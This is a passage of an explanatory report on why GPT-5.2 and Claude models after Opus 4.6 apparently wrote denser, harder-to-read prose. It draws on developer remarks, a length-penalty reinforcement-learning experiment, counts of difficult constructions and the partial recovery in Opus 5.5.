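Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that a questioner at a town hall for developers told Altman that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman agreed. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

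OpenAI's announcements fit his explanation. In February 2025 the company recommended GPT-4.5 for its natural conversation and its help with writing. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports results for coding, mathematics, science, spreadsheets, images and long documents, but none from a test devoted to writing. The closest is GDPval, in which experts compare the model's work products, such as presentations, with those of professionals. Apart from that, OpenAI credits one version of the model with better "technical writing". However, the list of benchmarks reflects what OpenAI chose to advertise and is only a rough guide to how it trained the model.

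Neglect alone can't explain a decline in GPT-5.2's writing. If OpenAI had only stopped working on prose, GPT-5.2 should have written about as well as its predecessors. If it wrote worse, it must have lost some writing ability in the new training, missed some training that GPT-4.5 had received, or started from a pretrained model that was weaker at prose.

The timing is uncertain too. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, between the two models that the questioner compared, and Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called it clearly better at creative writing than earlier OpenAI models. If so, the writing got worse in the four months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. But this was one columnist's impression, and a model can write better stories and still explain things badly. The criticism of GPT-5.2 is equally informal. Wilkins's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* cites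 a blogger who found its tone flatter and its translations worse.

### Claude after Opus 4.6

Anthropic released four Opus models in 2026 after Opus 4.6. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) dates Opus 4.7 to April, 4.8 to May, 5 to July and 5.5 to September. On 23 September, Jackson Kernion, who works on fine-tuning Claude at Anthropic, explained why Opus 4.6 had been the last Opus model to write well. This report relies on a Chinese summary of his explanation by the technology outlet ITHome, which 凤凰网 published as *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), so his exact wording may have differed.

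According to the summary, Anthropic optimised the later models more for mathematics and code. It also trained them heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models, and they learned to write for that audience. A language model has a far larger working memory than a person and detects finer details, so text that suits a model can seem overloaded to a human.

By then users called the style Claudish. In June, slhck.info (2026) reported that when Claude revised a document, it tended to refute claims the text had never explained and relied on phrases such as "the corrections matter because". The blogger guessed that the habit came from training on code. This is plausible, because a programmer reviewing a change wants to know what was wrong with the old version, while most readers of a document don't know an old version existed.

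Altman described a shortage of attention to writing, whereas Kernion described training that included a great deal of expository writing, but for models rather than people. Counting genres would not reveal this gap in coverage, since explanations for models and for people both count as technical writing.

### How technical training could change prose

Both accounts depend on the fact that a program can score code and mathematics but not prose. A developer who wants to do more reinforcement learning will therefore find most suitable tasks in technical subjects. The program's score also doesn't depend on how a solution reads, so a clear proof and a cramped one earn the same reward if they reach the same answer.

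One possible reason for the cramped style to spread is that longer answers use more computing power and fill up the model's context. In its announcement, OpenAI presents GPT-5.2's "greater token efficiency" as an advantage but does not say that it penalised length in training.

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested whether a length penalty would change a model's grammar. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to turn structured records of events into English sentences. The model could express each event in two correct ways, and in most cases one was shorter, as with "she said that it rained" and "she said it rained". A coefficient λ set the length penalty, and some runs also had a KL penalty (β = 0.04).

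The formula for preference training in the first section suggests what to expect. If each token costs λ and the short version saves *d* tokens, then

new odds of the short version = old odds × exp(λ*d* / β)

Suppose the model originally left out "that" half the time. With β at 0.04, a penalty of 0.01 per token raises the short version's share to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 raises it to 92%. As β approaches zero, even a tiny penalty pushes the share towards 100%.

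In the experiment, the model's preference for short versions grew gradually with λ when the KL penalty was used. Without it, every run with any length penalty ended with the model choosing the short version almost every time. People don't choose the short version this consistently. They are more likely to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which helps the reader at a difficult point.

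The model also began to leave out "that" after "sure" and "so", although it had not been trained on those constructions. But when Clark and colleagues tested four unrelated pairs of constructions, the preference for brevity spread only to genitives, and only without the KL penalty. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can make a small model drop optional words, but weaker evidence that such a penalty produces a dense style in general.

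When the team removed both penalties, the model's preference for the short version ended anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the random seed. A model can therefore develop a strong habit by chance, without any reward for it. Developers who drop the KL penalty, as Ettinger and colleagues did in the last stage of training Olmo 3, remove one protection against this.

Kernion's explanation also involves a reader that tolerates dense text. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, a paper from June 2026, describes BabelTele, text written for models that is far more compact than ordinary prose. If models can follow such text, rewarding a model for being understood by another model does little to encourage clear writing for people. The dense style could then carry over to ordinary conversation, much as Jo's game-show training affected stories.

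Reinforcement learning on technical tasks may not be the only cause. *The Density of Thought* (2026) reports that language models' preference for complex, dense text grew by 21.3% between GPT-2 XL (2019) and Mistral 7B (2023). Both models predate the recent emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so part of the tendency probably comes from earlier stages of training.

### Counting difficult constructions

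Clark and colleagues also checked whether current models' writing is hard to read. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine leading or nearly leading models, including four Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6. They also collected essays and chats from smaller open models. They counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. The plainer versions below are only illustrations.

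| Construction | Example | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | calendar it | put it in your calendar |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | this asymmetry bites | this asymmetry causes a problem |
| Stacked nouns | horror movie soundtrack generator | a program that writes soundtracks for horror movies |
| Relative clause without "that" | the error the update caused | the error that the update caused |
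| Rare word pair | the tests verified red | we checked that the tests fail |

Most of the plainer versions are longer. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) measures density as the ratio of content words to function words, such as "in" and "your". "Calendar it" scores 1 and "put it in your calendar" scores 0.67.

All nine models used rare word pairs more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs meant for living things. In conversation, most of them also strung more nouns together and left out "that" more often. But the human texts were not always a fair match. For conversation, they were film subtitles, which are naturally simpler than an explanation of a tax rule, for example.

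A second comparison avoids this problem. The team had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. If a difficult construction disappears in translation, the model could have said the same thing more simply. Rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects mostly became less frequent in the leading models' text after translation. Rare word pairs changed little or not at all in text by the Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model, so translation does not always make them less frequent.

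Olmo 3 provides the best evidence about training. The effect was larger in Instruct than in the base model, and larger still in Think, where it matched the leading commercial models. This fits the proposed cause, since Think's training data is mostly mathematics, science and code. However, Instruct was trained from a copy of Think made after Think's supervised fine-tuning, so either Think's later stages added difficult constructions or Instruct's chat data removed some. If the chat data removed them, ordinary further training can partly reverse the habit.

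Clark and colleagues did not ask people to read the texts, so they measured the causes of difficulty rather than difficulty itself. Their counts are also a poor measure of a story's quality, since a novelist may have good reasons to write that a secret "eats" someone.

### Readers who have seen it all before

Readers may also have changed. Someone who sees the same turn of phrase in every email, report and chat will tire of it, even if it seemed fresh at first. A model's style could therefore seem worse from one version to the next without changing. Readers would tire sooner because post-trained models write in a narrow range of styles.

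Complaints seem to follow a pattern partly independent of the model. NinjaHawk (2026) notes in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* that people tend to praise a new model for a week or two, then begin to say it has deteriorated. The blogger tested Opus 5.5 every day on the same 78 questions. It scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, and the changes were within the margin of error. The questions were about science and mathematics, so the test could have missed a change in style.

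*Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) reports that a website called Parse gave the same 1,500 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and found a large rise in answers containing "I'd". Reader fatigue cannot explain a change in counts from identical prompts, so the style did change, although using "I'd" more often does not in itself make the writing worse. For readers who dislike it, the change would add to the effect of fatigue.

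A blind test could help show whether the writing got worse or readers grew tired of it. Researchers would give the same prompts to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, or to Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, and show the answers to heavy users of chatbots and to people who rarely use them. If both groups preferred the older model, its writing was probably better. If only the heavy users did, fatigue would be the likelier cause. Altman's answer and the summary of Kernion's remarks include no such results. There is reasonable evidence that recent models write densely, but only testimony that they write worse than earlier models.

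### Recovery in Opus 5.5

According to the ITHome summary, Kernion said that the more a developer trains a model on mathematics and code, the more it must reward brief explanations that people can easily follow. He thought Anthropic had struck a better balance in Opus 5.5, and he had not been as satisfied with a model's writing since Opus 4.6. The summary adds that Opus 5.5 has not necessarily surpassed Opus 4.6.

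Clark and colleagues' counts support part of this. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult constructions across chat, coding and essays, and in eight of these the 95% intervals did not overlap. Several comparisons use the same texts, so they are not independent, but the direction is consistent. The study shows an improvement on Opus 5, but it did not include Opus 4.6, so it does not show whether Opus 5 was worse than Opus 4.6.

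The improvement is also evidence that a model can gain technical skill without its prose becoming denser. This counts against the investor Jared Friedman's claim, in Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, that models have become worse at writing as they improved at code, and that the problem is structural because the same rewards flatten voice and style. Friedman gives no measurements, and he is inviting people to found companies that Y Combinator might fund. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports gains over Opus 5 in coding, mathematics and science, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model costs 40% less to run on typical work. Its sentences became easier to read as well. There may still be a trade-off, since the writing might have improved further with less technical training.

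How Anthropic did it is less certain. It may have added more explanations written for people, which would be a change in coverage. It may have kept the same prompts and changed what it rewarded, as Kernion's remarks suggest, or it may have spent more time and computing power on writing. The companies have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of coverage, reward and effort. Researchers could separate them with Olmo 3 by training two copies on the same technical problems, rewarding one for explanations that a model understands and the other for explanations that people understand.

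OpenAI's recovery is harder to judge. The three GPT-5.6 models in Clark and colleagues' study still used rare word pairs and inanimate subjects more often than people did. But the study did not include GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.2, so its results don't establish whether OpenAI has made the improvement Altman hoped for.
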